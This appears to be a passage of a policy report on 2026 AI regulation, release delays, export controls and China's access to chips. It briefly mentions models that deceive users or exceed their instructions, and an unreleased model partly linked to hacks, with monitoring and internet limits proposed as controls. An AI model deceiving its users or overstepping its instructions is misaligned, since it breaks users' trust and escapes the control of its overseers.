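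The White House finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes some of its contents, citing people familiar with it. The framework reportedly applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, though one source said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials want to vet models that are almost ready to launch, not early versions. Open-weight models appear to be exempt, as the headline of Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also indicates.

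*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret in mid-October. By then Trump had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). In November Trump accepted the idea of some guardrails, according to Reuters, but told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. As of December, the review is therefore officially voluntary for American developers, but the government has shown that it can withdraw a model overnight.

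Critics call this a licensing system without a law behind it. The online law journal Just Security argued that courts would quickly block compulsory approval unless Congress had authorized it, but export controls gave officials much of the same power. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 knowing what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the June directive followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Companies can't plan around an order that arrives after launch the way they can around a 30-day review.

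### Congress, the states and Europe

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely. A bill would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. Hearings need neither, so they will probably come first.

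Several bills on advanced AI already exist. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft that would also temporarily suspend some state laws. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to court review. Such a power could delay developers more than testing rules do, particularly if it covered models used only inside a company.

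The best-known state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Neither law makes a developer wait for the state's approval. The federal government has focused on a different kind of state law. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act, which regulates organisations that use AI to make decisions about people.

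The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, though models already on sale before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers of the largest models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model weights. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate.

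None of this stops an American company from training or selling a model in the United States. If complying with the European rules took too long, a company could launch in Europe later, as some have done with earlier products. The Act also covers Chinese models sold in Europe, so it does not single out Western developers.

### Voluntary delays

Anthropic held back its own models before the government did. Its employees began using Mythos Preview in February, but in April it gave access only to selected users. About two months later, in June, it released Fable 5 to the public, with the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards.

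After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, only two to six weeks after the planned October launch. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

Some of that time may really have been lost. A model that deceives its users or goes beyond its instructions is a poor research assistant, and the engineers who correct it have less time to work on its successor. But OpenAI would have had to fix such faults eventually, because customers do not want them either.

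One company's delay also leaves its American competitors free to continue. When OpenAI shelved its model, Anthropic was close behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index and ahead in software engineering. The American frontier would slow only if all the leading companies held back at once.

Some company leaders have publicly supported a slower pace, but slowing down together could break competition law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption, though they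 welcomed guidance from regulators. A company can still slow down on its own, but a coordinated slowdown would probably need the government's help.

None of these measures limited training. They differed in how far they affected internal use and release:

| Measure | Internal use | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign staff lost access | Withdrawn from all customers | 19 days |
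| Request on GPT-5.6 | No known limit | About 20 partners at first | 12 days |
| White House framework | Possibly limited during review | Review before partners get access | Up to 30 days, plus any partner-only period |
| California and New York laws | No ban | Disclosure and reporting | No fixed wait |
| EU AI Act | No ban | Conditions for sale in the EU | No fixed wait |
| Anthropic's staged release | Staff had access | Selected users first | About two months |
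| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No known limit | Cancelled | Two to six weeks until GPT-6.2 Astra |

### Do slower releases help China?

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on release and export could let Chinese rivals win at both developing models and selling them abroad. A foreign company that had built its software on Fable 5, for example, lost the model overnight. If it had downloaded an open-weight Chinese model instead, nobody could have taken it away. The White House framework also seems to exempt the open-weight models that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish, so only their American competitors have to decide whether to wait 30 days.

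Lost sales could slow American research because revenue helps pay for chips, but the losses have been small so far. Even if Anthropic had earned nothing during the 19-day withdrawal, it would have lost about $3.5 billion at its third-quarter rate, compared with spending commitments of about $895 billion. The actual loss was smaller because its other models stayed on sale. Anthropic earned more revenue in the following quarter than in the whole first half of the year, so most customers evidently did not leave for good. Distrust of access to American models may still have helped the cheaper Chinese models that slowed its growth.

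The argument that release delays slow development is weaker, because a company can build its next model while the last one waits for release. Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months and the government holds each one for a month. The public gets every model a month late, but the delays don't add up, so after a year the public is still one month behind rather than four. The delay makes the West's lead over Chinese models look smaller than it is.

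Delaying a model's release can even help research a little. In 2025 Anthropic spent about two-thirds as much on compute for running models as on compute for research and training. A company with fewer customers to serve for a few weeks can use some of the spare chips for experiments, as long as it can afford the lost revenue. Rivals also cannot train on the model's outputs during the delay.

The events of 2026 are consistent with this. The government interrupted the release of models from two of the three leading developers in June, and OpenAI shelved another in September, yet the lead in capability grew in November. Progress might have been faster without the interruptions, but they did not stop it. Repeated delays of several months would be more serious, because developers would have to pay for the next generation of chips without the income from the last generation of models.

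### What do safety rules cost?

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) estimates the cost of safety rules. Alexander used the budgets of two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, METR at $5 million a year and Apollo Research at $15 million, and estimated that a large company might pay $25 million for the same work. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

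People at AI companies told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested that all of this together would add 1% to the cost of training. Future rules, such as requirements for outside audits and technology to verify chips' locations, might add another 1%. Alexander estimated that America has a ten-to-one advantage in compute, worth one to two years of progress. If training became 2% more expensive, that advantage would fall to about 9.8 to one.

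That loss can be converted into time by assuming that every doubling of the compute advantage is worth the same number of months. A tenfold advantage is 3.3 doublings, so each is worth 3.6 to 7.2 months. The same method gives the cost if Alexander was far too optimistic:

| Cost added to training | Remaining advantage | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Alexander's estimate) | 9.8 to 1 | 3 to 6 days |
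| 10% | 9.1 to 1 | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 100% (ten rules that each add 10%) | 5 to 1 | 4 to 7 months |

Correcting some of the inputs does not change the estimate of the financial cost much. The United States has about seven times China's compute, not ten, but a 2% increase in cost reduces either lead by the same proportion. Alexander probably overestimated the cost of a single training run, since final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. But a company pays for testing from its whole budget, and 1% of Alexander's figure for GPT-6 is $250 million to $750 million, or 0.5 to 1.5% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

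Alexander's estimate is less accurate for waiting time. One per cent of a year is less than four days, but the government delayed GPT-5.6 for 12 days and Fable 5 for 19. Alexander was considering bills about disclosure and testing, not emergency orders from an administration that opposed regulation. The delays affected sales much more than training, so they do not change the conclusion about who is ahead. But they show that the text of safety laws is a poor guide to how long a government might delay a model.

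Alexander also argues that safety rules might increase the lead. SB 53 makes companies describe how they protect their model weights, and better security would make the weights harder for Chinese spies to steal. Chip-location technology would help officials find smuggled chips. Modest rules could also prevent a minor disaster that would frighten the government into imposing much stricter ones. The June directive makes that last argument more plausible, because officials had no agreed procedure and responded with a very blunt measure. It is harder to judge how much the rules improve security, since a company can describe its protections without strengthening them.

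Alexander cites estimates that selling advanced chips to China could cut America's advantage in newly added compute to about two to one, a much larger effect than any safety rule under discussion. Rules on the use of AI, like Colorado's, could also matter more than testing rules, because they might discourage schools, hospitals and small businesses from adopting AI. That would reduce developers' income but would not directly slow the training of frontier models.

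### When staff cannot use the model

Internal use matters more every year because AI does a growing share of AI research. The June directive gives a rough idea of how much losing that use could slow a company. Suppose that half of Anthropic's researchers were foreign nationals and could do no work for 19 days. If algorithms account for 30 to 53% of progress, as estimated earlier, the company would have lost three to five days of progress. The true loss was probably smaller, since those researchers could still use older models and their American colleagues could use the new ones.

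The August framework might go further. Nolan quotes an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, while the company held the models in a high-security environment. It is unclear whether this means all copies of the model or only the one under review. If it means all copies, the delays would add up, unlike delays to release.

Four 30-day reviews a year would keep a company's staff from using its newest model for 120 days. If each new model made research 10% faster than the one before, the company would lose about 11 days of progress a year. If each model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 60 days. Reviews that now delay progress by days a year could therefore delay it by months once AI systems do most of the research, even if their official length stays the same.

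Regulators have good reason to look at internal use, because a model can cause harm before its release. Nolan notes that a secret, unreleased OpenAI model was partly responsible for recent hacks. Instead of banning internal use, officials could require monitoring, limits on internet access or stronger security. Those conditions would have drawbacks too, but researchers could still use the model to build its successor.

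### China's own rules

China also regulates the release of AI models. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, companies that offer the public AI services capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules cover political content and issues such as discrimination and privacy. A chatbot that discusses forbidden subjects can therefore face delays that an American one would not.

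These rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop models or use them internally without offering them to the public there. Like the American measures, they restrict release but not training. Chinese developers can also choose to be careful, as Moonshot was with Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

Chinese regulation would therefore do little to protect American companies' lead during a long pause. It may delay a Chinese product's launch at home, but it would not stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from training a better model during that time.

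### A long American pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop. If American developers alone accepted a similar pause today, it would affect the West's lead much more than any testing rule would.

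Since the best Chinese models are roughly a year behind on scaling01's trend lines, a six-month American pause would let them close about half the gap, and a one-year pause nearly all of it. These estimates assume that the Chinese trend would continue without new American models to learn from, so they may overstate how much China would catch up.

American companies could recover some of the time lost to a pause. If they kept buying chips during a one-year pause, they could start again with far larger training runs. They could also keep looking for better algorithms if the pause allowed small experiments. But investors might refuse to pay for chips that could not train new models, and researchers might leave for companies or countries where they could. A pause on large training runs would set American companies back less than a pause on all AI research, but perhaps not by much if investors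 stopped funding them.

A short pause might still be worthwhile if developers had found a serious danger and needed time to fix it. The American lead provides that time, but the United States could not do this often without China's cooperation.

### A joint slowdown

According to Alexander, most people who want to pause AI want China to pause too. The campaign group Pause AI asks for an international treaty, enforced well enough that each country can trust the others to have stopped.

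The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted a more detailed version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4's training. Owners of more than 16 advanced chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The agreement would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

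Inspectors could enforce the limits on chips because few factories make the chips. They could compare the factories' sales with the chips in registered data centres, then check what those data centres were running. A secret frontier training run would need tens of thousands of chips outside registered data centres and a large supply of electricity, both hard to hide.

Cheating is still the main objection. If better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year, then after three years a hidden data centre could do work that would have taken 8 to 216 times as much compute at the start. The draft therefore restricts research, but inspectors would find it much harder to check what a few researchers are thinking about than to count chips.

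The current American lead makes cheating on an agreement less dangerous. A secret project with a tenth of China's chips would have only about a seventieth of America's compute, and it would start roughly a year behind. If inspectors discovered it within a few months, American companies could resume training while they were still ahead. Late discovery would be more dangerous if China had caught up before the agreement began.

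The same lead gives China a reason to refuse an immediate freeze, which would leave it in second place. The United States could then break the agreement from a stronger position. China might accept a limit high enough for its developers to reach the American level before both sides stopped, but the United States would then have to give up its lead to get the agreement.

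## Could Chinese developers, or anyone else, move ahead?

China is the only country outside the West whose developers are close enough to take advantage of a Western slowdown. Their biggest handicap is a shortage of chips. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, will probably produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese developers could catch up during a long slowdown, but to move ahead before 2030 they would probably need better ideas as well as more time. If only one American company stalled, another American company would most likely take the lead.

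### Where China gets its computing power

Almost every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records show roughly where the chips end up. China's share of AI computing power since 2022 is about 10%, even counting the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share was 72% over the same period and rose to 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, so its average chip is a little more than half as powerful as the world average.

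Chinese developers can make chips at home, smuggle them, import the ones American rules allow, or rent them abroad. The estimates below use Nvidia's H100 as the unit:

| Source | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Legal imports of Nvidia's H200 | Up to 1 million, but few may arrive |
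| Chips rented in foreign data centres | 670,000 to 9 million |

Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China, which implies a total of around 2 million. Trade records offer some support. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 2.8 million by starting from demand, though its author admits to a lot of guesswork.

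Legal chip imports could have made a large difference. Under a January 2026 rule, the US government began to consider sales to China of the H200, which has about the same processing power as the H100 but faster memory. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to a million H200s, more than Huawei's output for the year. But Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips, and in August TrendForce (2026) still considered successful H200 shipments highly uncertain.

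The figure for rented chips is the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million, because American cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. The true figure is probably well below 9 million, since that would be nearly half of the world's AI computing power.

### Why Huawei cannot simply make more chips

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, quotes a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The forecast comes from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company might make by their processing power. Both percentages are deliberately generous to Huawei, assuming it makes twice as many chips as in McGuire's central case.

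Epoch AI reached a similar figure by working out how many chips Huawei could build with the memory it can get (*Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, updated September 2026).

| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's output in 2026 | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| McGuire, central case | 1 million | Under 3% | 1% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 1.5 million | Under 4% | No estimate |
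| Epoch AI, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | 240,000 | About 0.5% | About 1% in 2028 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the processing power, so the total processing power of Nvidia's chips is about 25 times that of Huawei's.

The chips are weaker partly because American and allied export controls stop ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has to use older machines that print with longer wavelengths of light. To draw very fine circuits, it exposes each layer several times, which costs more and ruins more chips. Even then, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

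Huawei could compensate with larger chips, but a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of its phone chips work, and each has an area of 137 square millimetres, then the share of 800-square-millimetre chips that would work at the same rate of defects is

0.7^(800/137) ≈ 12%

Huawei has therefore made the pieces of silicon in its newest chip, the Ascend 950, about 40% smaller than those in its predecessor.

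The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an even tighter limit for now. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Huawei will probably use up its share in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, of which 240,000 will use Chinese HBM, 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 750,000 will use slower memory that suits only some kinds of work.

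More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would close only part of Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But Nvidia also gets more computing power from each gigabyte, and that advantage should grow from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period. Nvidia would therefore still produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028, down from about 200 times in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

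Huawei's best answer is to connect more chips. Its next system links 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's standard system links 72. This works well when software can keep most communication between neighbouring chips, but Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Others have since done better. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

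DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). That would take half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, yet together the chips would have only about as much processing power as 80,000 H100s.

### Could China catch up in chips by 2030, or later?

Epoch AI also worked through an optimistic case for China. It assumed that Chinese memory factories would process 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Nvidia would still have produced about seven times that amount in 2028.

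The Chinese government's target is also modest by American standards. Hart reports a goal of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 10 million H100s, less than half of what Nvidia will ship in 2026 alone.

Forecasts for the 2030s are more favourable to China. According to AllMind's *Can China achieve AI supremacy?*, the investment research firm Bernstein estimates that China could match American computing power by 2035, or have more than three times as much if electricity shortages held America back. The estimate assumes that nearly $1 trillion is invested in data centres and that Chinese chips become at least half as efficient as American ones, up from a quarter today. China's computing power is currently growing more slowly than America's, and would have to grow about 24% faster every year to close a sevenfold gap in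 nine years.

Much depends on whether China can build its own extreme ultraviolet machines. A laboratory in Shenzhen has a prototype, but commercial production is probably years away, according to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), written for a US House committee. As an alternative, Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits in its AI chips from 2030, which would double the number of transistors in the same area without finer printing. Nvidia expects to stack chips made with a much finer process in 2028.

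If Western progress stalled before 2030, China would therefore still be short of chips. Huawei's 2026 output adds about 44% to the 2 million H100 equivalents China had at the end of 2025, and other Chinese chipmakers add some on top of that. If China's total grew roughly 1.5-fold a year, it would take almost five years to match the American total, even if the American total stopped growing.

### The November rule on rented chips

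Until November 2026, most Chinese companies could legally use Nvidia's best chips by renting them in countries such as Malaysia or Indonesia. Export controls covered chips shipped to China, but generally not the use of chips abroad over the internet. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report in The Information that chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3.

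A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this route. Anyone who ships American chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The limit is low for training. If 750 H100s ran for three months at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a ninth of the usual estimate for training GPT-4. A company might be able to rent smaller numbers of chips at many sites, but training needs chips that can exchange data quickly. Scattered chips are more useful for answering customers' questions, which would free some of the company's other chips for training.

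The rule affected Moonshot almost at once. The week the government announced it, the company dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia (The Information, *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). Moonshot was already short of computing power. In July it stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscribers because it could not keep up with demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, will need even more computing power because the company planned to make it much larger than K3 (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

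Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. If it lost all access to foreign computing power, it would expect the interval to grow to 12 months or more, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027 instead of early in the year. Z.ai's next flagship may also slip into 2027, partly for the same reason.

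On scaling01's trend line, Moonshot needs about a year to reach Fable 5.2's level. If each release brought the same improvement but took twice as long, it would need about two years. That is close to a worst case, because a model that takes longer to build may also improve more, and Moonshot is looking for chips in Europe. The estimate comes from anonymous insiders, who may have reasons to exaggerate the damage. But if they are even half right, the rule will add more to the American lead than all the release delays of 2026 took from it.

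### Do export controls hold China back?

McGuire and Anthropic argue that they do, because Chinese companies have excellent researchers and plenty of electricity, and computing power is the one important input they lack. Anthropic adds that a shortage of chips slows the search for better algorithms. It believes that stricter controls, together with measures against distillation, could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, but several Chinese executives agree that their companies lack computing power, and DeepSeek has repeatedly called it the company's biggest constraint.

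Chan accepts that the controls slow China in the near term but argues that they may speed up its chip industry later. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. Chinese suppliers had 41% by 2025, and TrendForce expects them to have nearly 90% of the high-end market in 2026. Developers who once used only Nvidia's software now help Huawei find and fix faults in Huawei's software.

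Market share exaggerates this progress, though. If Nvidia cannot sell its best chips in China, Chinese companies gain share even without making more chips. In 2014, eight years before the main American controls, China set out to lead the world in semiconductors, so it would have built up its industry to some extent without them. The controls probably added urgency and guaranteed Chinese chipmakers customers.

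The controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to get more from limited resources. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers copied open-source AI projects to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for Chinese projects and 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power. The comparison with American projects makes a general boom in AI a less likely explanation, but the study cannot prove that the controls caused the change.

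Z.ai, for example, says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large. Such methods help Chinese developers stay close to American companies but help them less in overtaking, because Chinese companies publish many of their methods and American companies can apply them with seven times as much computing power.

The two views are compatible if they apply to different periods. Until about 2030, China loses far more computing power to the controls than its own factories can replace. In the 2030s, the industry that the controls helped to create might give China a supply of chips that Washington cannot cut off. A stall in 2027 would therefore favour China less than the same stall in 2035.

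### Money and expectations

Chinese developers also have much less money. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese government support is large but does not close the gap. Hart puts planned investment in AI computing at $532 billion over five years. That averages about $106 billion a year, about a seventh of the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta now expect to invest in 2026.

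More money would not fix this quickly. McGuire argues that Chinese cloud companies invest so little mainly because they can't buy enough good chips. If American investors lost interest in AI, Chinese companies could probably keep spending at their present rate, but they could not overtake the Americans by spending more until Chinese factories produced more chips.

Leading Chinese researchers were cautious about their country's chances when they spoke in Beijing in January 2026. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20%. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and that serving customers took up most of Alibaba's. Tang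 Jie of Z.ai thought the gap might be widening because American companies kept their best models private.

Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful and said a Chinese company could lead the world in AI in three to five years. Yao pointed to electric cars, where Chinese companies went from followers to leaders, but also said that China lacked researchers willing to take risks on entirely new approaches. Chinese developers would need to take such risks to overtake their Western rivals.

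The speakers made these rough judgements at a conference, before Kimi K3 came within about five months of the best American models. They were estimating the chance of overtaking in general, and would presumably give a higher figure if American progress stopped for two years.

### Is Beijing trying to build advanced AI?

A Western slowdown would help China more if its government wanted to build advanced AI first. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term close in meaning to advanced AI. According to Chan, they want useful AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, which their "AI Plus" programme promotes. They particularly emphasise robots, because China already makes most of the parts.

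Anthropic disagrees and describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. Some facts support this. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about building AGI. The latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls, and the government limits foreign travel by leading AI specialists. But a government might take these steps to avoid depending on American technology, even if it doesn't believe that whoever builds advanced AI first will gain a decisive advantage.

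How China uses its chips is better evidence than official statements. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, points out that each country divides its computing power among many companies. In the group's *AI 2027* scenario, China catches up by putting two-thirds of its chips into one national project. Two-thirds of China's actual total at the end of 2025 would have been about 1.3 million H100 equivalents. Anthropic had over 1 million then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. China could therefore give one developer about as much computing power as a leading American company had, though Anthropic's has grown quickly since.

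Pooling chips on that scale would mean taking them from Alibaba, Tencent and others that use them to serve customers, which would run counter to spreading AI through the economy. It would also be technically difficult, because the chips are of many kinds and in many places. Nothing suggests that Beijing has started such a project. But it could still do so, and a long American stall might persuade Chinese leaders that they could build advanced AI first.

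### Europe, the Gulf, Japan and South Korea

No country besides the United States and China is close to taking the lead. The writer Poleg shows that the two together account for about 82% of the world's AI computing power and nearly all of the computing power used to train the frontier models in an Epoch AI database.

Europe has about 5% of the world's computing power, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Even in the forecast's optimistic scenario, where Europe decides in 2026 to build far more data centres, its share reaches only 15% by 2031, because large data centres take years to build. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) also considers Europe unlikely to catch up. Mistral trained its best model on fewer than 4,000 chips.

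The Gulf states, Japan, South Korea and every other country share the remaining 13% or so. The Gulf states have money and energy, but they need American permission to buy advanced chips. The United States planned to sell 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to the United Arab Emirates in 2025, which McGuire calculates would have half the processing power of all the Huawei chips made in China that year. That is enough for a serious developer, but far too little to lead. South Korea makes most of the world's HBM and Japan supplies essential chipmaking materials and machines, so either could slow American companies by cutting off supplies, but neither has a developer near the frontier. If Europe, Japan or South Korea did take the lead, the lead would stay within the West.

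### If only one American company stalls

A stall at one of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is far more likely than a stall at all three, and the other two would benefit first. The five developers with the most computing power, which are these three, Meta and xAI, are all American. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. If one of them ran out of money, the cloud companies could rent the same chips to a competitor, subject to existing contracts, and many of its researchers could find jobs at competitors nearby.

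The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI came out within about a week of each other in November 2026, while Chinese developers needed roughly another year to reach the same level. If Anthropic stopped improving its models for months, it could therefore lose its lead to OpenAI long before a Chinese developer such as Moonshot caught up.

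## How do rivals gain from the leader's work, and can they pass it?

Chinese developers stay within about a year of American ones with roughly a seventh of the computing power. They manage this partly because American companies have already shown what works and their models can help train other models. If American developers stopped, Chinese progress would probably slow once Chinese developers reached the American level, though nobody has good evidence on how much. It would not stop, because Chinese companies also invent their own methods.

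### Why following is cheaper

Training a model to a fixed level of performance gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better chips and better algorithms both lowered the cost.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling training costs. The access effect lets more developers afford capabilities that already exist. The performance effect lets every developer, including the richest, build a better model for the same money. Existing capabilities therefore spread, but new ones still appear first at the developers that spend the most on compute.

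Suppose the leader has seven times as much compute as the follower, neither adds any, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for any given result each year. The follower could match the leader's present best model after 2.8 years. By then, the leader could train a model that would have taken seven times its compute at the start. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the follower would need only 13 months, but the leader would have advanced by the same factor of seven in that time. The follower would catch up only if the leader stopped or reached a ceiling on performance.

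This example assumes that both developers get every new algorithm, which is less true than it used to be. OpenAI published the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but it published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods spread only when they leak, when researchers change employers, or when someone else has the same idea.

Knowing that something is possible helps rivals even when they have no paper to copy. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several other runners achieved soon after the first. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and very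 roughly guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

But a follower still has to reproduce the leader's work. A finished product reveals little about how its developer made it, so the follower usually needs experiments to work out a new method. Even if it understood the method on the day of the leader's release, it might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving.

### Papers and open models

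Published research helps both sides, but American companies have more chips to apply it with. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

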